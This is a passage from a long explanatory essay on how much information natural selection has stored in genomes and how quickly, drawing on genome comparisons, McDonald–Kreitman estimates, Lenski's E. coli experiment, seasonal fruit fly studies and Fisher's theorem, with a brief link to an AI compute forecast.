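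The human genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes, so under weak selection its length is a tighter limit than mutation. But weak selection could never fill the genome, because it specifies each base only loosely. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 kept about two-thirds of its 1,000 sites in the better state, which stored 0.088 bits per site. If selection stored that much at every base of the human genome, the total would be 33 megabytes.

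In real genomes, selection is strong at some sites and weak at others. Sites also interfere with one another, especially when the total cost exceeds about 0.1 or when there is no recombination. Hledík and colleagues could not prove a general limit on maintaining information like the one they proved for gaining it.

### The share of the human genome that selection conserves

Theory alone therefore leaves a very wide range of possible totals. The ENCODE consortium reported in 2012 that 80% of the human genome takes part in some biochemical activity. In 2017 the biologist Dan Graur used birth rates to argue that at most 25% can be functional. *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional*, by Grens, reports Graur's calculation that if 80% were functional, the average couple would need 15 children to make up for harmful mutations. But such calculations depend on how many mutations each death removes, and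 Hledík and colleagues cite later work that found harmful mutations do not severely limit the functional share.

Comparing genomes gives more direct evidence. Selection removes harmful changes, so DNA stays similar across species where changes would do harm. DNA without a function changes freely, and geneticists usually estimate how fast from ancestral repeats, the remains of mobile pieces of DNA that inserted themselves into the genome long ago.

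*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much DNA selection protects from insertions and deletions. These fall at random in DNA without a function, so long stretches without any are rare there. The estimate is based on how many more long stretches there are than chance would produce. Humans and mice share about 69 million protected bases, and humans and horses share about 111 million. The total is higher for closer relatives because less DNA has gained or lost a function since they separated. Extrapolating to no separation gives an estimate of 253 million protected bases in humans today, with a range of 220 to 286 million.

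The Zoonomia project compared single bases in 240 species of placental mammal. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, scored each human base by how much less it had changed than ancestral repeats had. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that selection conserves at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the human genome. The same method gave estimates ranging from 239 million bases in mice to 359 million in chimpanzees, but they could not tell whether such differences were real. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that the method ignores known variation in the mutation rate along chromosomes. He also puts the human share at 11.6%, because he divides by a smaller genome length.

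*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mutations are harmful in 7 to 9% of noncoding DNA, the roughly 99% of the genome that does not code for proteins. The estimate is based on genetic differences between living people. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in one kind of DNA is a sign of selection there. *Population genetic models of GERP scores suggest pervasive turnover of constrained sites* gives a lower figure of 4.51%, from a model in which sites can gain or lose function over time.

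The table converts these shares to megabytes at the maximum of two bits per base, treating noncoding DNA as 3 billion bases.

| Source | Share conserved | Millions of bases | Most they could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Population genetic models of GERP scores* | 4.51% of noncoding DNA | 135 | 34 megabytes |
| Di and colleagues | 7–9% of noncoding DNA | 210–270 | 53–68 megabytes |
| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% (7.1–9.2%) | 253 (220–286) | 63 megabytes (55–72) |
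| Christmas and colleagues | at least 10.7% | at least 332 | 83 megabytes |

All four exceed Yudkowsky's 100 million bases, but only by a factor of about one to three. They also suggest that one death must remove several mutations. With 253 to 332 million conserved bases in each copy of the genome, a child gets six to eight new mutations in conserved DNA. Even if only a third of them were harmful, each birth would add at least two harmful mutations. If each death removed only one, no family size would be large enough for deaths to remove harmful mutations as fast as births added them.

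### What a conserved base holds

The megabyte figures in the table overestimate the information, because most conserved bases can vary to some extent. The amino acid glycine, for example, has four codons, which differ only in their third base. Selection for glycine narrows 64 possible codons to four, which is 4 bits for three bases instead of 6. Christmas and colleagues found significant conservation at 74% of coding positions where any change alters the protein, but at only 18.5% of those where no change does. Proteins that switch genes on and off also tolerate some variation in the sequences they bind to and in where those sequences lie. The method of Rands and colleagues detects selection against insertions and deletions, which can do damage even where the exact bases don't matter.

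At an average of one bit per base, the conserved DNA in the two largest estimates would hold 32 to 42 megabytes. The remaining 2.7 billion or so bases could add to this, even though selection on each is too weak to detect. They would hold about 3 megabytes at a hundredth of a bit each, or about 30 megabytes at the simulation's figure of 0.088 bits. A few tens of megabytes seems the most plausible total, but nobody has measured how many bits the conserved DNA or the rest holds.

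Comparisons between species also miss recent changes of function. A sequence that became useful only in primates has had little time to stand out as conserved, and in distant mammals it is either missing or free to vary. Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, found 267,410 binding sites for gene-controlling proteins that selection conserves in primates but not in other placental mammals. Di and colleagues estimate that the most conserved 5% of noncoding sites account for less than 20% of harmful noncoding mutations.

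The opposite error is possible, because DNA can look conserved after it has stopped working. Most mammals have a working copy of *CMAH*, a gene for an enzyme that modifies a sugar on the surface of cells. Humans have lost 92 bases of the gene, which disables it, but a comparison dominated by other mammals may still score the remaining human sequence as important.

### Genome size as a measure of what evolution learned

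Genome length is a poor guide to how much information selection has put into a genome. The average plant genome in the survey of the world's DNA is almost twice as long as the human one, but few people would conclude that selection has put twice as much information into it. In humans, at least 85% of the sequence shows no detectable sign of selection.

Even an exact figure for the useful information in the genome today would leave out what selection built up and was later lost. Rands and colleagues estimate that about 200 million bases of conserved noncoding DNA have gained or lost their function since our ancestors split from those of the platypus, some 228 million years ago. A great deal of information must have been lost, so the total that selection has ever built up could be much larger than what remains.

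This matters for Cotra's genome anchor, another of the biological quantities she used to forecast AI. She assumed that a transformative AI would have about as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the human genome has bytes, or 750 million. That figure counts every base at two bits, including junk DNA. Using 60 megabytes instead would reduce the estimate of training computation by about a factor of ten, since she assumed that training data rises nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. This correction is small next to the anchor's other uncertainties, especially whether a byte of DNA corresponds to one parameter. The genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns for itself, while a network's parameters also store what it learns.

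## Rates of adaptive change inferred from comparing genomes

The amount of useful information in a genome does not reveal how quickly selection put it there. To estimate a rate, geneticists compare two species whose ancestors separated at a roughly known date. They align the genomes, so that each base sits opposite the one in the other species that descends from the same ancestral base, and count the positions that differ. Changes accumulate along both lines of descent, so the rate is the share of differing bases, *d*, divided by twice the time since the split, *T*:

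rate = *d* ÷ 2*T*

Human and chimpanzee DNA differs at about 1.23% of aligned bases. If the two lineages split 6 million years ago, the rate of change is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per base per year, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per generation of 25 years. That is about twice the mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ that geneticists find by comparing children with their parents.

The mismatch arises mainly because the DNA began to diverge before the species did. The ancestral population already contained different versions of most stretches of DNA, and any two copies in it had a common ancestor 2*N*e generations earlier on average, where *N*e is the effective population size. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates *N*e for that population at 198,000. This adds about 400,000 generations, or 10 million years, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

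Mutation and drift can produce this rate without selection. Neutral substitutions accumulate at the mutation rate whatever the population size, because a larger population produces more mutations but each has a smaller chance of spreading to everyone. Each copy of the human genome gains about 36 new mutations per generation, so if all of them were neutral, the human lineage would have accumulated 8.6 million substitutions over the 240,000 generations since the split. A raw count of differences therefore mostly reflects the mutation rate and the time since the split.

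### Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes

An international consortium published the first comprehensive comparison of the human and chimpanzee genomes in 2005. The Broad Institute's announcement, *comparison human and chimpanzee genomes reveals striking similarities and differences*, lists about 35 million single-base differences and another 5 million places where one species gained or lost DNA. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn (2006), in *What makes us human*, put the total length of these gains and losses at about 90 million bases. Including them raises the overall difference to about 4%, from 1.23% for single-base differences alone. Excluding single-base differences that also vary within one of the species reduces the 1.23% to 1.06%, according to *The Jewels of Our Genome*.

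The totals rose as geneticists aligned more DNA. *MUMmer4*, a paper on alignment software, reports a difference of 1.93% across 2.78 billion bases, while the 2005 comparison covered 2.4 billion. The newer figure may also include more small gains and losses of DNA.

The 2005 draft of the chimpanzee genome had gaps, many of them in repeated sequences that the methods of the time could not assemble. Yoo and colleagues filled nearly all such gaps, producing 215 ape chromosomes with no breaks. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome, depending on the comparison, has no simple one-to-one match in another.

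These percentages are a poor measure of how much evolution has happened. A single copying error can lengthen or shorten a run of repeats by thousands of bases, and a single duplication can add 100,000 unmatched bases. Alignment programs also align repeats poorly. Even the two copies of the genome in one gorilla don't match over about 14% of their length.

Proteins differ much less than you might expect from these totals. In the 2005 comparison, 29% of genes coded for identical proteins in both species, and the typical human protein had acquired only one change of its own since the split.

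### The McDonald–Kreitman test

To find out how many protein changes selection drove, geneticists need to know how many would have happened without it. They estimate this from silent changes, which swap one codon for another that codes for the same amino acid. These changes are close to neutral because they leave the protein unchanged.

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman proposed counting silent and protein-changing mutations both among the variants within a species and among the differences between species. *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis* explains why the comparison works. Mutations that selection favours are rare and spread quickly, so they add almost nothing to the variation within a species at any moment. But they are much more likely than neutral mutations to spread to the whole species, so they build up as differences between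 species.

*Adaptive Evolution of Genes Involved in the Regulation of Germline Stem Cells* gives these counts for *Yb*, a gene in two species of fruit fly:

| | Variants within species | Differences between species |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes | 86 | 62 |
| Protein changes | 80 | 149 |

Within the species there are 80 protein changes for every 86 silent ones. At that ratio, the 62 silent differences between the species should come with about 58 protein differences. There are in fact 149, so 91 of them, or 61%, are surplus. Geneticists call this share α, the proportion of protein changes that selection drove. With *D* for differences, *P* for variants, and the subscripts n for protein changes and s for silent ones, the formula is:

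α = 1 − (*D*s × *P*n) ÷ (*D*n × *P*s)

Single genes usually have too few changes for a reliable answer. Of the eight genes in the same study, only *Yb* and one other gave a clear result after correction for the number of tests. For two of the other six, the formula gives 0.70 and −0.46, and chance could explain both. Most estimates of α therefore combine thousands of genes.

### A negative answer for humans

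Rivera-Colón, Rehmann and Kern (2026), in *MKado*, applied the test to 12,437 human genes. For variation within the species they used the genomes of 178 Yoruba people from West Africa, and for differences between species they used the orangutan:

| | Variants among people | Differences from the orangutan |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes | 47,838 | 188,325 |
| Protein changes | 44,850 | 94,578 |

The formula gives an α of −0.87, but a proportion can't be negative. The ratio among people predicts almost 177,000 protein differences, nearly twice the actual number. The prediction is too high because many protein variants in people are slightly harmful. They remain in the population for a while, which inflates the count of variants, but selection usually removes them before they spread to everyone.

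Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so one remedy is to ignore rare variants. When Rivera-Colón and colleagues left out variants found in fewer than 15% of genome copies, the weighted average of α across genes rose from −0.85 to −0.09. They then used the asymptotic version of the test, which calculates α separately for variants at each frequency and extends the trend to 100%, where a variant has replaced all other versions. This gave an α of 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.075 to 0.253.

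Using the chimpanzee instead of the orangutan gave 0.075, with an interval from −1.22 to 0.11. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on fewer differences. But the orangutan figure is an average over both lines of descent for more than 18 million years, and adaptation could have been rarer in the last six million.

### Estimates across species

Estimates for fruit flies are much higher. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* cites estimates of about half, and in one case up to 95%, with roughly 60% for genes on the X chromosome. *Genomic basis of ecological niche divergence among cryptic sister species* reports about a quarter for two species of midge. In *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte*, the figure for maize and its wild relative teosinte depends on which population supplies the variants.

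Human proteins also differ in α. In *An efficient and robust ABC approach*, Murga-Moreno, Casillas and colleagues (2024) used the genomes of 661 people of African descent to estimate α for human proteins known to interact with viruses.

| Species | Data | α |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | several studies | about 0.5, up to 0.95 |
| Midges | 8,031 gene alignments | 0.251 (0.192–0.308) |
| Maize and teosinte | several populations | 0.097 to 0.282 |
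| Humans, compared with orangutan | 12,437 genes, 178 people | 0.163 (0.075–0.253) |
| Humans, compared with chimpanzee | 12,437 genes, 178 people | 0.075 (−1.22 to 0.11) |
| Human proteins that interact with viruses | 661 people | 0.248 (0.165–0.414) |

Published estimates of the share of substitutions that were adaptive range from almost zero to roughly 90%. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, suspects that part of this range comes from differences in method and in the choice of genes. The choice of genes does seem to matter. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* found no sign of adaptive substitutions in the most conserved genes of any species it covered, and the highest share in genes under intermediate constraint.

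A different method gives some support to the fruit fly figures. Li and Stephan (2006), in *Inferring the Demographic History and Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Drosophila*, looked for recent selective sweeps, which leave stretches of unusually low diversity. They estimated that about 160 beneficial mutations had swept through the X chromosome of African *D. melanogaster* in 60,000 years, or 600,000 generations. The X makes up a little under a fifth of the fly's genome, so this implies about 0.0015 sweeps per generation across the whole genome, compared with Buffalo's figure of 0.0023. Li and Stephan could not detect mutations with an advantage below 0.05%, so the true rate may be higher.

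### Adaptive protein changes in the human line

Multiplying α by the number of protein changes in the human line gives the number that selection drove. Rivera-Colón and colleagues counted 37,120 protein differences between humans and chimpanzees in their 12,437 genes. About half should belong to the human line, which is 18,560. If the rest of the 20,000 or so human genes changed at the same rate, the total is about 30,000. With an α of 0.163:

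30,000 × 0.163 ≈ 4,900 adaptive protein substitutions

The confidence interval for α gives a range of 2,200 to 7,600, which accounts only for sampling error. The range also assumes that the long-term α from the orangutan comparison applies to the period since the chimpanzee split, but the chimpanzee comparison is compatible with an α of zero.

Halving the differences between humans and chimpanzees is a shortcut. *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* more carefully assigns a change to the human line if chimpanzees and orangutans have the same base and all people have another. Halving should be accurate enough here, because the two lines have had equal time to change and α is far less certain than the halved count.

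The estimate of 4,900 substitutions, or one every 49 generations, is about six times the 800 that Haldane's limit allows and twice the 2,500 that Nei and Felsenstein's formula gives with a 10% surplus of offspring. But a surplus of 21% would raise their limit to 4,900, and the human surplus could easily have been larger than that. Ewens's limit of 10,000, for mutations with a 1% advantage, is about twice the estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, Haldane's assumptions were too strict for our ancestors.

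Older estimates were higher still. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn cite a comparison of humans with macaques that suggested up to one adaptive substitution every 200 years. At that rate, there would have been 30,000 since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, three times Ewens's figure. The newer estimate works out to one every 1,200 years.

Many of these changes probably had little to do with intelligence. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn describe a survey of more than 11,000 human and chimpanzee genes in which 304 showed signs of adaptive evolution. Genes for immune defence, sperm and egg production, cell death and the senses were over-represented among them. Genes active in the brain tend to change slowly, though another study found 47 with a particularly strong sign of adaptation. Murga-Moreno and colleagues found the highest α, 0.57, in proteins that interact with rhinoviruses, which cause colds.

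The number of bits depends on how much information each substitution represents. The table gives three ways to convert 4,900 substitutions:

| Measure | Bits per substitution | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| One base specified out of four | 2 | 9,800 |
| Divergence from evolution without selection, for a 0.1% advantage | 3.9 | 19,000 |
| Kimura's measure, starting from one copy in 40,000 | 15.3 | 75,000 |

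The middle row takes the average gain for such a mutation from Hledík and colleagues' formulas and divides it by the mutation's chance of success, about one in 500. All three rows assume that every gain lasted, and Kimura's measure also assumes that every variant began as a single new copy.

The totals range from 1.2 to 9.4 kilobytes, or 0.04 to 0.31 bits per generation. These rates are below even Worden's limit of one bit per generation for four offspring per pair. The totals are less than a thousandth of the few tens of megabytes that the whole genome plausibly holds.

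### Regulatory DNA and human accelerated regions

Protein comparisons leave out most conserved DNA, which lies outside the coding parts of genes. Much of this DNA regulates when and where genes are active. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn mention an experiment that placed 12 human promoters (sequences where the copying of a gene begins) and their chimpanzee counterparts in cultured cells. Seven of the 12 pairs differed significantly in activity. This shows that regulation has changed, but not that selection favoured the changes.

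The McDonald–Kreitman test is harder to apply here because no equivalent of the genetic code shows which changes are silent. Geneticists have to choose some nearby DNA as the neutral standard instead. *Natural Selection in Transcription Factor–DNA Interaction Motifs* applies the test to the short sequences that gene-controlling proteins bind. It pools these sequences because each contains too few variants to give a precise estimate on its own.

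The regulatory total could be far larger than the protein total. The 2005 comparison estimated that up to 3 million of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are in genes or other functional DNA, and half of these, up to 1.5 million, would have arisen in the human line. If selection drove 1% of those, it produced 15,000 adaptive substitutions, three times the estimate for proteins. At 16%, the share in proteins, the total would be about 240,000, or one per generation, which would exceed even Ewens's limit of 100,000 for mutations with a 0.1% advantage. Nobody has a reliable estimate of α for all this DNA, so the number of adaptive changes in the whole genome is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

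Some geneticists look instead for individual places in the genome where humans changed unusually fast. Human accelerated regions are sequences that stayed nearly the same in other mammals for tens of millions of years and then changed rapidly in the human line. The most extreme, HAR1, is 118 bases long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two of them, but humans differ from chimpanzees at 18. HAR1 is part of a gene that makes RNA but no protein and is active in the developing cerebral cortex while neurons are moving into place.

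If HAR1 had only lost its function, it would have changed at the neutral rate, which predicts less than one change in its 118 bases. It has 18, so something must have sped up its evolution. Selection is an obvious candidate. Another is a process unrelated to fitness that favours replacing an A or a T with a G or a C, which is what happened in all 18 changes.

Yoo and colleagues used a broader definition that does not require earlier conservation. They counted changes along the human lineage and found 3,268 regions that had evolved unusually quickly, compared with 1,581 in earlier, incomplete genomes. The complete genomes added repeated DNA, and the fast-evolving regions are five times as common in long duplicated segments as expected by chance. The method does not correct for differences in mutation rate, so the total is not a count of adaptations. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete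 genomes* refines such lists by including several human genomes, which helps to separate changes that all people share from variation among them.

Some of the regions are still good leads. One lies in *ADCYAP1*. This gene is less active in the speech-related motor cortex of humans, and in the corresponding neurons of songbirds, than in related species that do not learn vocal sounds. In one type of human neuron, the region carries chemical marks that are missing from the same type of neuron in macaques, marmosets and mice. These differences are consistent with the region having a role in speech, but do not prove it.

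### Adaptation without substitutions

A population can adapt without completing a single substitution. Suppose 1,000 sites affect height equally, and the variant for greater height makes up half the copies at each. People then carry 1,000 of these variants on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. If selection raises the frequency at every site from 50% to 52%, the average becomes 1,040. About 96% of people now carry more than the old average of 1,000, but both variants remain at every site, so a comparison with another species would show no adaptive substitutions.

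Once the population reaches the best height, selection no longer shifts the variants' frequencies in one direction. Drift may later raise some variants to 100% and eliminate others, but those substitutions will look much like neutral ones. Detecting this kind of adaptation requires measuring frequencies as they change. The shift is small, about 1.2 bits for one copy of the genome by the divergence measure, even though the change in height would be obvious.

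### What can bias the estimates

The test uses today's variation to estimate how strictly selection removed harmful mutations over millions of years. This fails if the population size has changed. In a simulation by Murga-Moreno and colleagues, a population shrank from 1,000 to 50, which made selection less able to remove harmful variants. The true α was 0.195, but the asymptotic test gave 0.050. The human line also seems to have shrunk, from an effective size of 198,000 to about 20,000, so its α could be too low. For a species that had recovered from a long period of small numbers, α would be too high, because many slightly harmful mutations would have spread to everyone during that period and the test would count them as adaptations.

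Slightly harmful variants can still bias the asymptotic test, because its estimate depends on how the trend is extrapolated to 100%. Slightly beneficial variants can also bias it, because they spread slowly enough to appear among today's variants. In another of the simulations, they lowered the estimate to 0.20, when the true value was 0.37.

Biased gene conversion can make some substitutions look adaptive when they have nothing to do with fitness. When the two parental copies of a chromosome swap DNA and differ at a base, the repair process favours G or C over A or T. If a person with one copy of each version passes on the G or C version 50.05% of the time, that version spreads as if it had a 0.1% advantage, even if it does nothing useful. Galtier describes the process as a major confounding factor in the search for selection. It could explain HAR1's 18 changes and may have produced other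 accelerated regions.

Other substitutions are beneficial but only repair earlier damage. If a slightly harmful mutation spreads by chance and a later one repairs it, α includes the repair, although the protein works no better than it did before the damage. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* tries to separate out such repairs. It uses an alignment of many mammals to predict which amino acids work best at each position, then checks whether beneficial mutations in six other groups restore one of those amino acids.

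Sweeps also carry neighbouring DNA with them. Cai, Macpherson and colleagues (2009), in *Pervasive Hitchhiking at Coding and Regulatory Sites in Humans*, looked for this effect in patterns of human variation. Hitchhiking does not change the number of neutral substitutions. If a sweep makes one of 40,000 copies the ancestor of all later ones, a neutral mutation nearby has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being on that copy, the same as its chance of spreading to the whole population by drift. But sweeps can also spread slightly harmful mutations to the whole population, and the test may count these as adaptive.

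The mutation rate and the date of the split matter less. Neither appears in the formula for α, because the silent changes in the same genes have had the same time to accumulate. They do affect the estimated number of generations. Yoo and colleagues date the human-chimpanzee split to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* uses about 7 million. At 25 years per generation, this gives 220,000 to 280,000 generations, which would change Haldane's limit only from 800 to between about 730 and 930.

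### The dispute over how common adaptation is

*Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* sums up the neutral theory in three claims: nearly all new mutations are neutral or strongly harmful, most differences between species are neutral, and selection has little effect on nearby neutral variants. If α is about half or more, the evidence from fruit flies contradicts the second claim for proteins. Evidence of linked selection in fruit flies contradicts the third.

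In 2018 the geneticists Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued, in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, that genome data had overturned the neutral theory and that biologists should stop treating it as the default explanation. Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that the theory had always given a large role to selection against harmful mutations. They also argued that changes in population size, together with the removal of harmful mutations, can leave patterns that look like adaptation, and that researchers should work out what those processes would produce before attributing anything to beneficial mutations.

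The disagreement is partly about what the neutral theory means. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, which takes the neutralist side, argues that linked selection does not refute the theory's main idea, because a nearly neutral mutation can spread by being linked to a beneficial one. Sweeps would even make selection against slightly harmful mutations less effective, by reducing the effective population size.

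Galtier thinks the founders were right that drift is important but somewhat overstated how many changes are neutral. Galtier also suggests that biologists' views may depend on whether they study large vertebrates, in which drift is strong, or flies and microbes, in which it is weak. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* predicts that the argument will continue for the foreseeable future.

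The two sides may disagree less about human proteins than their rhetoric suggests. Kern co-wrote *MKado*, and even the upper end of its range for α attributes only a quarter of the protein changes to adaptation.

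## Rates of evolution measured in experiments, wild populations and ancient DNA

Comparing two living species gives an average rate of evolution over millions of years and misses changes that later reversed. Biologists can also measure evolution over much shorter periods by following a population for many generations or by reading DNA from skeletons of known age. These short-term rates are usually far higher than the long-term averages.

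### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day since, with a few interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium, a routine described in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. Each population grows from about 5 million cells to about 500 million before its glucose runs out. This hundredfold increase takes log₂(100) doublings, the figure used in *FREQ-Seq2*, so each day adds about 6.6 generations.

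The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the laboratory froze them all because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiment later resumed, and *Bacterial evolution during human infection* reports that it has passed 75,000 generations.

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor in equal numbers and let them compete for a day. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria double three times for every two doublings of the ancestor. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements, as *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum. The other was a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no maximum. The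 power law fitted much better, and when they fitted it to only the early data, it predicted the later data well. In their version, fitness after *t* generations is (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095, which gives these values:

| Generations | Fitness relative to the ancestor | Average gain per 1,000 generations since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 0.025 |
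| 20,000 | 1.55 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.005 |

The rate of improvement fell more than 25-fold, although the flasks, food and population size stayed the same. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces a slowdown like this because beneficial mutations compete with each other and a given mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one.

In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues published the results of sequencing the frozen samples through 60,000 generations. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors*, which reuses their data, notes that mutations accumulated at an almost steady rate while the gains in fitness shrank. Counting substitutions in these flasks would therefore be a poor way to estimate how quickly the bacteria were improving.

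Six of the populations kept a normal mutation rate, and each acquired roughly 100 mutations in 60,000 generations. (The other six evolved faulty DNA repair and acquired far more.) At 6.6 generations a day, 60,000 generations take about 9,000 days. With 500 million new cells a day, each population produced about 4.5 × 10¹² cells. If between half and all of the 100 mutations were beneficial, each population produced 45 to 90 billion cells for every beneficial mutation that took over.

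Most of those cells carried no new mutation. *E. coli* makes about one copying error per ten billion bases, and its genome has 4.6 million bases, so each population produced about 2 billion mutations, enough to make every possible single-base change about 150 times. Most of these mutations arose late in each day's growth, in cells that the researchers then threw away, and only about ten copies of each change would have survived even one transfer.

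The figure of 45 to 90 billion cells per beneficial mutation depends on the size of the flask, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the rest of life. A flask ten times larger would have used ten times as many cells but fixed only slightly more mutations, because beneficial mutations compete with each other in large asexual populations. If 50 billion cells per mutation held everywhere, the 10⁴⁰ cells that may have lived on Earth would have produced 2 × 10²⁹ beneficial mutations. Split equally among a trillion species, that would be enough for each to replace every base in an average bacterial genome about 60 billion times.

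### The population that learned to eat citrate

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to do so and grew much denser. None of the others had evolved it by generation 60,000, by which time the 12 populations had produced about 5 × 10¹³ cells in total.

Zachary Blount, then Lenski's student, revived frozen cells from different times in that population's history and let them evolve again. Only cells from after about generation 20,000 evolved citrate use a second time. An earlier mutation had apparently made citrate use easier to evolve. The decisive change was a duplication that put a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present.

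Citrate use appeared in Lenski's flasks only after tens of trillions of cells, but a group at the University of Idaho later evolved it 46 separate times, in some cases within about a dozen generations, by giving the bacteria plenty of citrate and little else to eat. In Lenski's flasks, a cell with a weak ability to use citrate gained little from it, because there was glucose to compete for and a fresh supply each morning. How many cells it takes for a trait to evolve therefore depends heavily on how much its first, weak version helps cells in their environment. This is a serious problem for estimating how hard an ancient trait was to evolve from the number of organisms alive at the time.

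### Fruit flies and the seasons

Sexual populations with plenty of existing variation can change much faster. *A cosmopolitan inversion facilitates seasonal adaptation in overwintering Drosophila* reports that wild fruit flies in temperate places go through about 15 generations a year, so several generations live through each season. In 2014 Alan Bergland and colleagues compared flies from a Pennsylvania orchard in spring and autumn over three years. Of the roughly half a million variants they tested, they found about 1,750 whose frequencies rose and fell with the seasons, though they expected up to 30% of these to be false positives. A later comparison of 20 populations in North America and Europe also found parallel seasonal shifts, and recent weather helped predict their direction.

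Some of these shifts imply very strong selection. For example, if a variant goes from 40% to 60% in ten generations, its carriers must have an advantage of about 8% per generation, ten times the typical advantage detected in ancient human DNA.

Wild flies might also migrate between orchards, which would change frequencies without selection. To rule this out, Seth Rudman and colleagues (2022) put the same mixture of flies into ten large outdoor cages and followed them for about ten generations, from summer to late autumn. Frequencies shifted in parallel across the cages within one to four generations, and the direction of selection changed repeatedly. Rudman's team estimated that selection had affected more than 60% of the genome, directly or through linkage. *Drosophila melanogaster pigmentation demonstrates adaptive phenotypic parallelism over multiple spatiotemporal scales* reports that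 flies' colouring also evolved in parallel in similar cages, in fewer than 15 generations.

Many more variants shift in frequency than selection acts on, because neighbouring variants tend to rise and fall together. This is especially true inside an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped round and seldom recombines with the normal version. *Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment* (Orozco-terWengel, Kapun and colleagues, 2012) reported almost 5,000 variants that had changed more than drift would explain after 15 generations. Many of these probably changed only because they were near variants under selection. Some variants kept rising, while others rose quickly and then levelled off well before spreading through the whole population.

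These seasonal gains do not last. Suppose 1,750 independent variants rise from 50% to 60% frequency each summer and fall back each winter. By the divergence measure, each variant has gained 0.029 bits by the end of summer, for a total of about 51 bits. Adding up the gains from a century of summers gives 5,100 bits, even though the variants are back at 50% every spring.

### Fisher's theorem in wild animals

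Fruit fly studies measure how far gene frequencies shift, while Fisher's theorem gives a way to measure how fast selection raises a population's average fitness. If fitness passes unchanged from parent to offspring, a type with relative fitness *w* goes from a share *x* of the population to a share *xw* in one generation. The new average fitness is the sum of *xw*², which equals 1 + *V*, where *V* is the variance in relative fitness. In the earlier example of a population split between fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9, *V* is 0.01, so the average rises by 1%.

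Offspring only partly resemble their parents in fitness, so Fisher used the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that comes from the separate average effects of genes. His theorem states that natural selection raises mean relative fitness each generation by an amount equal to the additive genetic variance in relative fitness.

To estimate this variance, biologists need family trees and lifetime counts of offspring for a whole wild population. If close relatives resemble each other in how many offspring they leave, more than shared surroundings would explain, genes are probably responsible. In 2022 Timothée Bonnet and colleagues did this for 19 populations of wild birds and mammals that field workers had followed for decades. The additive genetic variance in relative fitness averaged about 0.185, around twice what earlier studies had suggested. By Fisher's theorem,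 selection alone would raise fitness by 18.5% per generation. (In the information bound of Hledík and colleagues, this variance would allow a sexual population of 10,000 about 2,700 bits per generation.)

Populations vary a great deal. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports that genes account for about a quarter of the variation in lifetime breeding success among female baboons in Kenya, entirely by affecting whether a female survives long enough to raise her first young. In *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022) estimated that the genetic variation in fitness among common terns was close to zero, but even with 28 years of data on about 6,000 birds, the estimates were so uncertain that the true value might not be small. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels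 of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, also found very little genetic variation in fitness among red squirrels. An average over 19 populations is more useful than any one of these estimates, but well-studied populations of birds and mammals may not be typical of animals in general.

### Why the populations do not grow

If fitness really rose by 18.5% per generation, and this meant more surviving offspring, a population would multiply more than 20-million-fold in 100 generations. None of the 19 populations is on course to grow nearly that much.

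Fisher's theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that selection causes. Harder winters, evolving parasites and new harmful mutations reduce fitness. Some of the variance that Bonnet and colleagues measured probably reflects selection removing those mutations rather than any improvement.

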